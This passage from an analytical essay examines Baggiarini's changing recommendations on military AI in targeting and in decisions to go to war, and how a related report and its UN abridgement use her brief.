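None of the three recommendations is a ban. In December 2023, Baggiarini wanted machine learning kept out of targeting. In the 2024 talk, she described AI decision-support tools as "likely an unavoidable part" of future decisions to go to war, and the 2025 brief assumes that the Australian military is adopting AI. She may think that a ban has become unrealistic. But this leaves a stricter rule for using AI to choose targets than for using it to decide whether to go to war, and Baggiarini does not explain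 why.

The report's recommendation to ban the automation of decisions to go to war comes from Jenny Davis, a sociologist at Vanderbilt University. In her own brief, Erskine asks governments to state explicitly that political and military leaders remain responsible for those decisions whatever the software advises, which would directly answer Baggiarini's worry about anonymity. Other contributors are more hopeful, such as Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, who think AI could help leaders in a nuclear crisis recognise that an adversary is acting out of fear. Crediting Baggiarini with the whole report would misrepresent her views, because she did not propose the ban and does not seem to share this optimism.

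Erskine also prepared an abridged version for the UN Secretary-General, under a General Assembly resolution on military AI. It reproduces Baggiarini's brief almost word for word, including the recommendation addressed to the Australian Defence Force, which is of little use to diplomats from other countries. The advice on political transparency applies more widely, but it is for governments that need their citizens to see a war as legitimate. Many UN members are not democracies, and the brief gives them little reason to explain a decision to go to war.
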